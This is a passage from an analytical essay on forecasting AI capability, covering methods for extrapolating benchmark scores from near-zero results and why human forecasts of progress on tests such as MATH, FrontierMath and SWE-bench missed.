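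Combining benchmarks solves part of this problem. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* uses 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks to place every model and benchmark on one scale. A model that scores zero on a hard test usually has a middling score on an easier one, so its capability can still be estimated and the trend in capability can still be tracked. The difficulty of the new test remains uncertain. When nearly every model fails, the scores lie on the flat part of the S-curve, and the paper notes that the method then tends to overestimate the benchmark's difficulty. A forecast based on that estimate would give too late a date for success.

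### Sampling until the model succeeds

A model that scores zero may still have a small chance of success. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, measured such chances by having a model attempt a problem repeatedly, with some randomness, until it succeeded once or twice or reached a limit of about 100,000 tries. If the first success comes on try 20,000, the estimated pass rate is 1 in 20,000, or 0.005%.

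They then fitted the formula

P = exp(−cN^(−α))

where P is the pass rate, N is the number of parameters, and c and α are constants they estimated from small models. Suppose, for example, that doubling a model's size raises its pass rate from 0.1% to 0.3%. The formula then gives 0.76% after another doubling, followed by 1.6% and 3.2%. On an ordinary test of 100 questions, the first few of these models would usually all score zero, and the last would seem to have gained the ability suddenly.

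To test the formula, Hu and colleagues trained two series of models and used those with up to 1.5 billion parameters to predict the pass rates of one with 2.4 billion. Their most detailed method fits a separate curve to each problem:

| Test | Predicted | Actual | Relative error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Writing code, first series | 5.987% | 5.990% | −0.05% |
| Writing code, second series | 4.402% | 4.279% | +2.9% |
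| Questions about dates | 0.352% | 0.346% | +1.7% |
| Naming a film from emoji | 0.311% | 0.261% | +19% |

These results are impressive for scores that an ordinary test could barely detect. But the headline error of 0.05% is the smallest of the four, and the target model was only 1.6 times as large as the largest one used for fitting. All four scores were below 6%, so the experiment did not show that the formula can predict when a model's score will leave the near-zero range.

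Other results in the paper suggest that the formula sometimes forecasts poorly. On five of eight tasks that involved learning from unusual examples, larger models improved faster than the formula allows, which would make its forecasts too low. On the other three, at least one of the smallest models failed all 100,000 of its tries. To explain the faster improvement, Hu and colleagues suggest that a model may contain several ways of solving a problem, and that a better one takes over as the model grows. They fitted curves that match this idea but did not look inside the models to check it. The method also doesn't work on multiple-choice tests, where lucky guesses would far outnumber the few questions a model can actually solve.

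Cost limits it further. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) notes that a single attempt at one British test of hacking ability costs about $3,000 to $5,000 with a leading model, so 100,000 attempts would cost at least $300 million.

### Formulas tested on later models

Tests of formulas on models left out of the fit have had mixed results. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, 2024) used about 100 public models and found that several abilities thought to appear suddenly follow a smooth S-curve that can be predicted from weaker models. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18. On the rest, scores jumped, fluctuated, fell or showed no trend as models improved.

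Some of the forecasts failed because they extrapolated too far. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) found that forecasts of a large model's pass rate were reliable only if the fit included a model trained with at least about a hundredth as much compute. The relative error then settled at around 10%. When the fit used only smaller models, the errors grew and the fitted constants became unreliable.

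These studies mostly concern models trained in similar ways. Forecasting the best score by any developer is harder. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues compared six formulas for doing this in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025). They sorted 38 models by release date, fitted each formula to the earlier models and tested it on the next group. The simplest formula predicted a model's benchmark score directly from its release date, with a typical error of 12.5 percentage points. Using the date to predict a summary of the model's scores on other benchmarks, and then using that summary to predict the benchmark score, reduced the error to 8.2 points.

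The forecasters used the second-best method, which had an error of 9.5 points, for their real forecasts because the data it needs were public for most leading models. This method extends the trend in ratings from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers, and then converts the rating into a benchmark score with an S-curve. They made separate forecasts for models in a simple standard setup and in the best public setups. Scores can differ greatly between the two. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% on SWE-bench Verified in their standard setup and 62.2% in the best public one.

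The next table compares their forecasts for January 2026 with the medians from the AI Digest survey and the results Epoch AI gives for the end of 2025.

| Benchmark | Formula, simple setup | Formula, best setups | Survey median | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | – | 1.1 | 1.13 |

On the first two benchmarks, the formula and the survey gave almost the same answers and made the same mistakes. On RE-Bench, the survey was far more accurate. Pimpale and colleagues had no RE-Bench scores from strong setups and warned that their figure might be too low. They expected models to match the human experts' score of 1 around December 2026, with a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033. Models did so about a year before the central estimate. That was inside the interval, but the interval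 was so wide that a miss was unlikely. The RE-Bench result is also less certain than the others because it covers only five of the seven tasks.

Pimpale and colleagues identified the most likely cause of error in advance. Nearly all their data came from models that had improved mainly through more training, while newer models such as o1 also gained from reasoning at length before answering. The MATH estimate had the same weakness on a larger scale. The formula nearly tied with the survey, but all three benchmarks started well above zero, where extrapolating by formula is easier.

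### Hints that make a hard test easier

When small models fail a test outright, their scores show no trend to extrapolate. In November 2026, Van Adrichem and colleagues addressed this by making the test gradually easier. They gave the model part of a correct solution to each problem, either the opening or the whole text with some words hidden. Small models that scored nearly zero without help began to succeed, and their scores rose smoothly as the hints grew.

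In its simplest form, their formula is

score = σ(β₁C + β₂H + β₃)

where σ is the logistic S-curve, C measures the model's size or training on a logarithmic scale, and H is the amount of help. The full version also allows for a minimum and a maximum score. More help acts much like a larger model, so the hinted scores show how steep the curve is. Setting H to zero then gives a forecast for a larger model without help.

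On the same data, ordinary curve-fitting gave forecasts that were too high in one case and too low in another. A curve fitted to the two smallest Qwen2.5 models predicted that the 32-billion-parameter version would score near 100% on a competition mathematics test. It scored 12%, and the hinted forecast was off by 3 points. On GSM8K, an ordinary curve put a large model 13 points below its actual score of 25.9%. Another version of the method, in which a stronger model helps choose each word, came within 3 points using models trained with at most a thousandth as much computing.

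Across all the model families and tests they compared, hints cut the median error from 21 points with the ordinary curve to 4.3. The ordinary curve was a weak baseline, though, because they deliberately chose cases where some models scored near zero. Only one of the five families was designed for this kind of study. They trained most sizes of that family three times and averaged the scores. With a single run per size, the average error rose from 3.3 points to 10.2. The method also requires a correct worked solution to every problem, so it can't be used on unsolved problems.

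Hendrycks and colleagues noticed in 2021 that giving models partial solutions raised their scores on MATH, so researchers could have tried something like this when the best unaided score was 6.9%. It would have given a better estimate of how a larger GPT-2 would do. To forecast Minerva's score, they would also have needed to know that Google was about to train a much larger model on mathematical web pages and choose its final answers by majority vote.

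## Why the forecasts missed, and whether the known cases are a fair sample

The formula for MATH failed because it assumed that only model size would change. The 2021 crowd could allow for better methods, but it missed too. Forecasters and their critics have suggested several reasons for such errors. Each reason implies that certain forecasts should miss in a particular direction, so the known results can be evidence for or against it.

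### Methods that did not exist yet

If forecasters go wrong because they can't foresee new methods, their forecasts should be far too low when one arrives before the deadline and about right when developers only refine existing methods. The MATH forecasts fit this pattern well. The crowd's median was almost 38 points too low in the year when Google combined mathematical web pages, worked steps and majority voting. A year later, all three medians were within 6 points of the result.

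The FrontierMath forecasts fit less well. OpenAI had announced o1, which reasons at length before answering, in September 2024, so the approach behind o3 was already public when early respondents to the 2025 survey gave a median forecast of about 10%. They only had to predict how much progress a known method would bring.

Todd (2026) describes a similar mistake in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, which reviews 18 months of forecasts by superforecasters, AI researchers, company heads and Todd himself. In early 2025, he could see that progress had sped up in 2024 but didn't know whether this would last. He often chose a number halfway between the faster trend and the older one, but progress stayed on the faster trend.

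Cotra's forecast that models would manage 24-hour software tasks by the end of 2026 went wrong in much the same way. Cotra (2026) explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the trend since 2019 implied somewhat under 20 hours, and that she went higher because recent progress looked faster. Her 20th percentile was about 15 hours and her 80th about 40, but within weeks a new model got halfway to 24 hours. Neither Todd nor Cotra attributes these errors to a new method.

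### Anchoring on the current score

Anchoring means staying too close to a number one has just seen. If anchoring causes the errors, an outdated starting figure should lower forecasts. The 2025 survey contains two accidental tests of this.

Respondents saw an estimate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI's combined annualized revenue, $4.7 billion, that relied on OpenAI's numbers from August 2024. Their median forecast for the end of 2025 was $16 billion, 3.4 times as much. Epoch AI later put the correct starting figure at about $6.4 billion. With the same growth from there, revenue would have reached about $22 billion, but it actually reached $30.4 billion. The outdated figure therefore explains roughly 40% of the error, and the rest came from expecting too little growth.

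On SWE-bench Verified, some respondents based their forecasts on a score of 55%, although o3 had already reached 71.7%. Anchoring on the lower score should have made the median forecast too low, but it was 7 points too high.

Odds are another way to compare a forecast with its starting score. *2025 in AI predictions* includes one person's prediction of 75% on Humanity's Last Exam, shown in the last row of the next table. The best model scored 8% when the test came out, according to the University of Sydney (2026), though the best score may have risen before the prediction was made.

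| Forecast | Starting score | Expected growth in odds | Actual growth in odds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MATH, June 2022 (Hypermind crowd) | 6.9% | 2 times | 14 times |
| FrontierMath, end of 2025 (respondents before o3) | 2% | 5 times | 34 times |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, hard section, 2026 (panel experts) | 7% | 2 times | 7 times within weeks |
| Remote Labor Index, end of 2026 (Manifold traders) | 2.5% | 17 times | 7 times by July |
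| Humanity's Last Exam, end of 2025 (one person) | 8% | 35 times | 7 times |

The first three rows look like anchoring, but the last two don't. Todd's account of his own errors suggests why low scores lead to anchoring. He hadn't fully appreciated that, measured in odds, a rise from 2% to 4% is about as large as a rise from 10% to 20%, rather than 10% to 12%. Someone who thinks in percentage points will see very little movement on a test where scores are near zero, even while models are improving quickly.

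### Judging machines by what people find hard

People may also judge how hard a task is for a machine by how hard it is for them. If so, their forecasts would be too low for rare skills and too high for things almost anyone can do.

Most of the evidence on why the forecasts missed comes from mathematics. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, whose median forecast was that AI would first solve an open problem of the Millennium kind in about 2054. OpenAI announced a solution to such a problem 21 months later. Todd had given a 7% chance of this happening by December 2027, partly because he expected a gap between hard problems with known answers, like those in FrontierMath, and problems that need a new idea. Christiano attributed part of his error about the olympiad to a related habit, overrating the difficulty of one's own field.

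The hacking test Cybench also fits this pattern, with a median forecast that was 20 points too low. Epoch AI read the reasons that a few dozen survey respondents gave and found that some stressed how hard the tasks were instead of extending the trend in scores.

A commenter on the 2025 olympiad result argued more specifically that people estimate how long a benchmark will last by comparing the prestige of a human who could get the current score with that of a human who could get the target score. The commenter used this idea to bet on rapid progress on the second ARC test, but sold the position after discovering that the market excluded commercial models.

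The second half of the explanation has less support. OSWorld consists of simple computer chores, such as adding page numbers to a document, so forecasts for it should have been too high, but they were more than 12 points too low.

### Weak effort or incentives

Samotsvety's forecast for MATH is the clearest evidence against blaming the misses on low pay and little care. Steinhardt paid the group well, yet its forecast was further off than the Hypermind crowd's.

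The 2025 survey suggests that carelessness can lower or raise a forecast. Epoch AI found that people who forecast less than 0.9 on RE-Bench tended to give thin explanations, such as calling the figure a naive guess. Other respondents forecast more than 1.82, which Epoch AI estimates is the highest average score the tasks allow, apparently without considering that there was a limit. Recent information seems to have mattered more than effort, since those who answered after the o3 announcement tended to rank higher.

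### A general leaning toward no change

The simplest explanation would be that people expect the future to look like the present. If so, their forecasts should be too low wherever something is growing, and hardly ever too high.

Many forecasts have been too high. In the 2022 tournament, both groups greatly overestimated carbon capture, and the 2021 crowd slightly overestimated progress on adversarial CIFAR-10. Traders gave nearly even odds that someone would claim an ARC prize, but no one did. Respondents to the 2025 survey expected the share of Americans naming technology as the country's most important problem to rise from about 0.4% to 2%, but it reached only about 0.6%.

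The most detailed over-prediction is AI 2027, a scenario of very rapid progress that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable quantities had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace, and they revised this to about 75% in July. They had expected the best SWE-bench Verified score to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached 74.5%. Todd notes in their defense that the scenario described the course of events they thought single most likely, which was earlier than their median forecast.

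In November 2026 the same forecasters found that their forecast had been too slow on another measure. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used METR's estimates to calculate how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own progress. If those estimates are right, the speed-up was five months ahead of the scenario, a result the forecasters called very unexpected.

Cotra has also erred in both directions, which a fixed habit of expecting little change can't explain. In a review on Planned Obsolescence, she noted that her forecasts for 2025 were somewhat too high on benchmarks and much too low on AI companies' revenue. People are usually accused of the opposite mistakes, underrating benchmark progress and overrating practical use.

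However, few of the forecasts that proved too high were made when models scored near zero. Humanity's Last Exam is the clearest case among AI benchmarks, and the only evidence for it is one person's remark. Forecasters could still be reluctant to expect change on tests that models have barely begun to solve, even if they aren't reluctant in general.

### Narrow ranges and the Metaculus tournaments

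If forecasters' ranges were too narrow, results would land both above and below them. Testing this takes tournaments with dozens of questions, because a handful of famous cases is too few. Such tournaments would also help test the broader claim in *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) that the MATH and MMLU misses are part of a "persistent pattern" of underestimating progress. According to the paper, forecasters were too low again in Steinhardt's follow-up for 2023. On MATH, Hypermind's crowd was too low, but Steinhardt and the Metaculus crowd were slightly too high.

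In 2019, Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions from Metaculus on benchmark scores, computing power, numbers of research papers and economic indicators. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, examined the 69 that had resolved, using the site's combined forecast when each question closed. Across all 69, the results were spread evenly over the percentiles of the forecasts, so there was no sign of bias.

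Forecasts were too low for benchmarks, though, and too high for computing power and paper counts. They were also slightly too high for economic indicators, but chance could explain the difference. The benchmark result supports the idea that people underestimate test scores in particular. It provides little evidence about near-zero scores, because Prieto did not sort benchmarks by starting point, and some of them measured how well a model predicts text, where "near zero" doesn't apply.

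Prieto also doubted that the other subjects were good measures of AI progress. One set of questions concerned the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations. Some of the top machines had none of the graphics processors that AI uses. Other questions concerned the number of new papers over six months, which may depend mainly on conference deadlines.

The forecasts were not very accurate. Their average logarithmic score was 0.701, on a scale where spreading probability evenly over the allowed range scores zero. About 70% of them scored above zero, but the average for all numerical questions on Metaculus was 2.17. The prize money evidently didn't raise the forecasts to that level, although Prieto acknowledges that the questions may have been harder than usual or that forecasters may have taken less care with them. Having more forecasters or a closer deadline was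 not associated with better scores.

Prieto's largest surprises were not near misses. None of them came from a paper that appeared the day before the deadline and transformed the score, as nearly happened with Minerva. When a forecast was too high, the result fell below its 10th percentile more often than between the 10th and the 50th. With well-chosen ranges, results would land between the 10th and the 50th four times as often as below the 10th, so this is good evidence that the ranges were too narrow on the low side.

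Prieto cites an analysis from July 2021 that found weak signs of the opposite bias, toward expecting too much progress. It covered 64 resolved questions of three kinds:

- **Yes-or-no questions.** The forecasts implied that about 17 of 41 developments would happen, and 11 did. If the questions were independent, a result that low would occur about 2.5% of the time. But the typical question lasted only 77 days, so this reveals little about forecasts for several years ahead.
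- **Numerical questions.** Progress was faster than expected on eight and slower on eight. Only two of the 16 results fell in the middle half of the forecast, where eight should have. Chance alone would produce two or fewer about once in 480 tries.
- **Questions about dates.** Six of seven events came earlier than predicted, which is weak evidence because most of the date questions had yet to resolve. Among all the date questions, including unresolved ones, forecasters had thought five events at least 75% likely to have happened by then, and only two had.

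Some results were slow for reasons unrelated to AI's abilities. On one task, nobody seemed to have tried for a better score. On another, a system had met the technical goal, but the rules also required its developers to submit the work to a journal, and they had not done so.

Two further checks found no strong bias in either direction. Prieto looked at 34 resolved questions from an earlier series, answered by leading Metaculus forecasters and AI safety experts, and saw no bias. *Exploring Metaculus's AI Track Record* reviewed 64 yes-or-no questions and 88 numerical ones. According to Prieto, Metaculus's forecasts on these questions were clearly better than chance but worse than the site's average.

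Overly narrow ranges therefore explain much about the size of forecasting errors on Metaculus, but they don't explain why the forecasts that missed were mostly too low when models scored near zero. Forecasters also don't always give overly narrow ranges. The benchmark ranges in the 2025 survey were about the right width.

### Predictions that people volunteer

Jessica Taylor collects public predictions about AI each year and checks old ones. Her *2025 in AI predictions* evaluates 12 about that year. Nine overestimated AI progress, though one of them was close. Elon Musk predicted in 2024 that AI would probably be smarter than any single human within a year. Anthropic's Dario Amodei expected AI to be writing 90% of code within three to six months, which Taylor judged false in the relevant sense. One prediction was partly right, and the critic Gary Marcus correctly predicted little progress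 on a list of difficult tasks.

The only clear underestimate was Taylor's own. In 2023 she described a word puzzle that asked for 20 words with exact patterns of repetition. She thought AI might solve that puzzle by 2025 but would still fail on something similar that people find easy. She later attributed her mistake mainly to reasoning models.

Taylor warns against taking the nine errors as typical. People who expect AI to be impressive soon are more likely to make striking predictions about the near future, and someone who expects an ordinary year has little reason to announce it. Her collection is a convenience sample, and most of the predictions in it aren't about benchmarks.

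Todd reached nearly the opposite conclusion about roughly the same period. He found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, experts did somewhat better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Progress the leaders expected in six months took six to 18 months. Part of the disagreement arises because Todd relied largely on panels and surveys, where cautious people also have to give a number.

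However, his comparison is itself biased toward finding that forecasts were too low. He published it in October 2026, when several of the forecasts weren't due until the end of that year or 2030. A forecast can be proved too low before its deadline, as his own was when FrontierMath reached 94% in September against the 32% he had forecast for December, but it can't be proved too high until the deadline arrives.

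### Which benchmarks people write about

Suppose researchers release 20 hard benchmarks, and forecasters give models a 10% chance of scoring above 50% on each within a year. If the forecasters are perfectly calibrated, models will pass that mark on about two. Those two will get articles and retrospectives, so anyone who reads only about them will conclude that the forecasts were much too low.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* states that models now master in months tests meant to last for years. Its example is Humanity's Last Exam, where scores rose 30 points in a year. A wider survey, *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026), gives a less dramatic picture. It studied 60 text benchmarks, some more than nine years old, and classed nearly half as saturated, meaning that they no longer separate the best models.

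Even this overstates how often models solve hard tests. Akhtar and colleagues found 190 benchmarks in developers' reports but kept only those that appeared in at least five reports, then added others to fill gaps. A test that developers tried once and dropped would usually be missing. Their saturation index also measures how close the top five models' scores are to each other, regardless of how high those scores are. On a 400-question test where those models score between 2% and 3%, the index is 0.96 out of 1, in its highest category. Akhtar and colleagues call this stagnation and distinguish it from a solved test, but they say the two are often hard to tell apart in practice.

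The way researchers build a hard test can also make early progress look surprising. Humanity's Last Exam tried each question on leading models and rejected those the models could answer. Suppose two equally capable models each answer 10% of the candidate questions, and their correct answers are unrelated. Removing every question the first model answered leaves it with a score near zero, while the second still scores 10%. Some of the first rise in scores on such a test may therefore involve no improvement in the models, and forecasters should expect it.

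### Misses with a shared cause

The MATH contest, the olympiad bets, the early FrontierMath answers and the survey about Millennium problems involved different people and rules, but all depended on how quickly language models would improve at mathematical reasoning. A group that misjudged this would probably have been wrong on every question.

By a standard formula, n results with an average correlation of ρ carry about as much information as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. Five misses with an average correlation of 0.7 would count as 5 / 3.8, or about 1.3, independent misses. Nobody has measured the real correlation, so 0.7 is only an illustration.

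Measurements of AI progress overlap as well. In an audit of 71 quantitative results, Costa found that 52 came from METR's measurements of task length. The squares of each source's share add up to 0.542, a concentration equivalent to having 1.85 sources of equal size. Costa's list is selective, and he doesn't blame METR, but the 52 results aren't independent checks because they rely on the same set of tasks. Epoch AI similarly notes that scores on the five benchmarks in the 2025 survey tend to rise together.

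Some underestimates were about things other than mathematics, including Cybench, the virology threshold and AI revenue. This makes it less likely that the whole record reflects a single surprise, although better general reasoning probably contributed to all three.

### Tests that stayed near zero

To find out whether people infer too much from near-zero scores, we would need forecasts about tests on which models then made no progress, and such forecasts are scarce. The first ARC test came out in 2019, and the best score was still 33% at the start of the 2024 contest, but the known market forecasts were made after those slow years. People tend to write forecasting questions about tests that are already getting attention, and tests get more attention once scores begin to rise.

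Forecasts can also go unscored because nobody resolves the questions. When the 2021 analysis of Metaculus came out, the person who had written many of the overdue AI questions promised to resolve up to 40 of them within weeks. Eighteen months later, that hadn't happened, so we don't know whether or how the missing results skew the sample.

Costa recommends that forecasters fix in advance how they will test a forecast against later results. A fair sample would also require choosing the benchmarks before seeing how models do on them. The yearly AI Digest survey comes closest to this. In 2025, four of its five benchmark results were above the median forecast, two of them only barely. If results were equally likely to fall above or below the median, at least four of five would fall above it about 19% of the time. Only FrontierMath started near zero in that survey, and only the Remote Labor Index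 clearly did in the next one. At one such benchmark a year, collecting twenty cases would take two decades.
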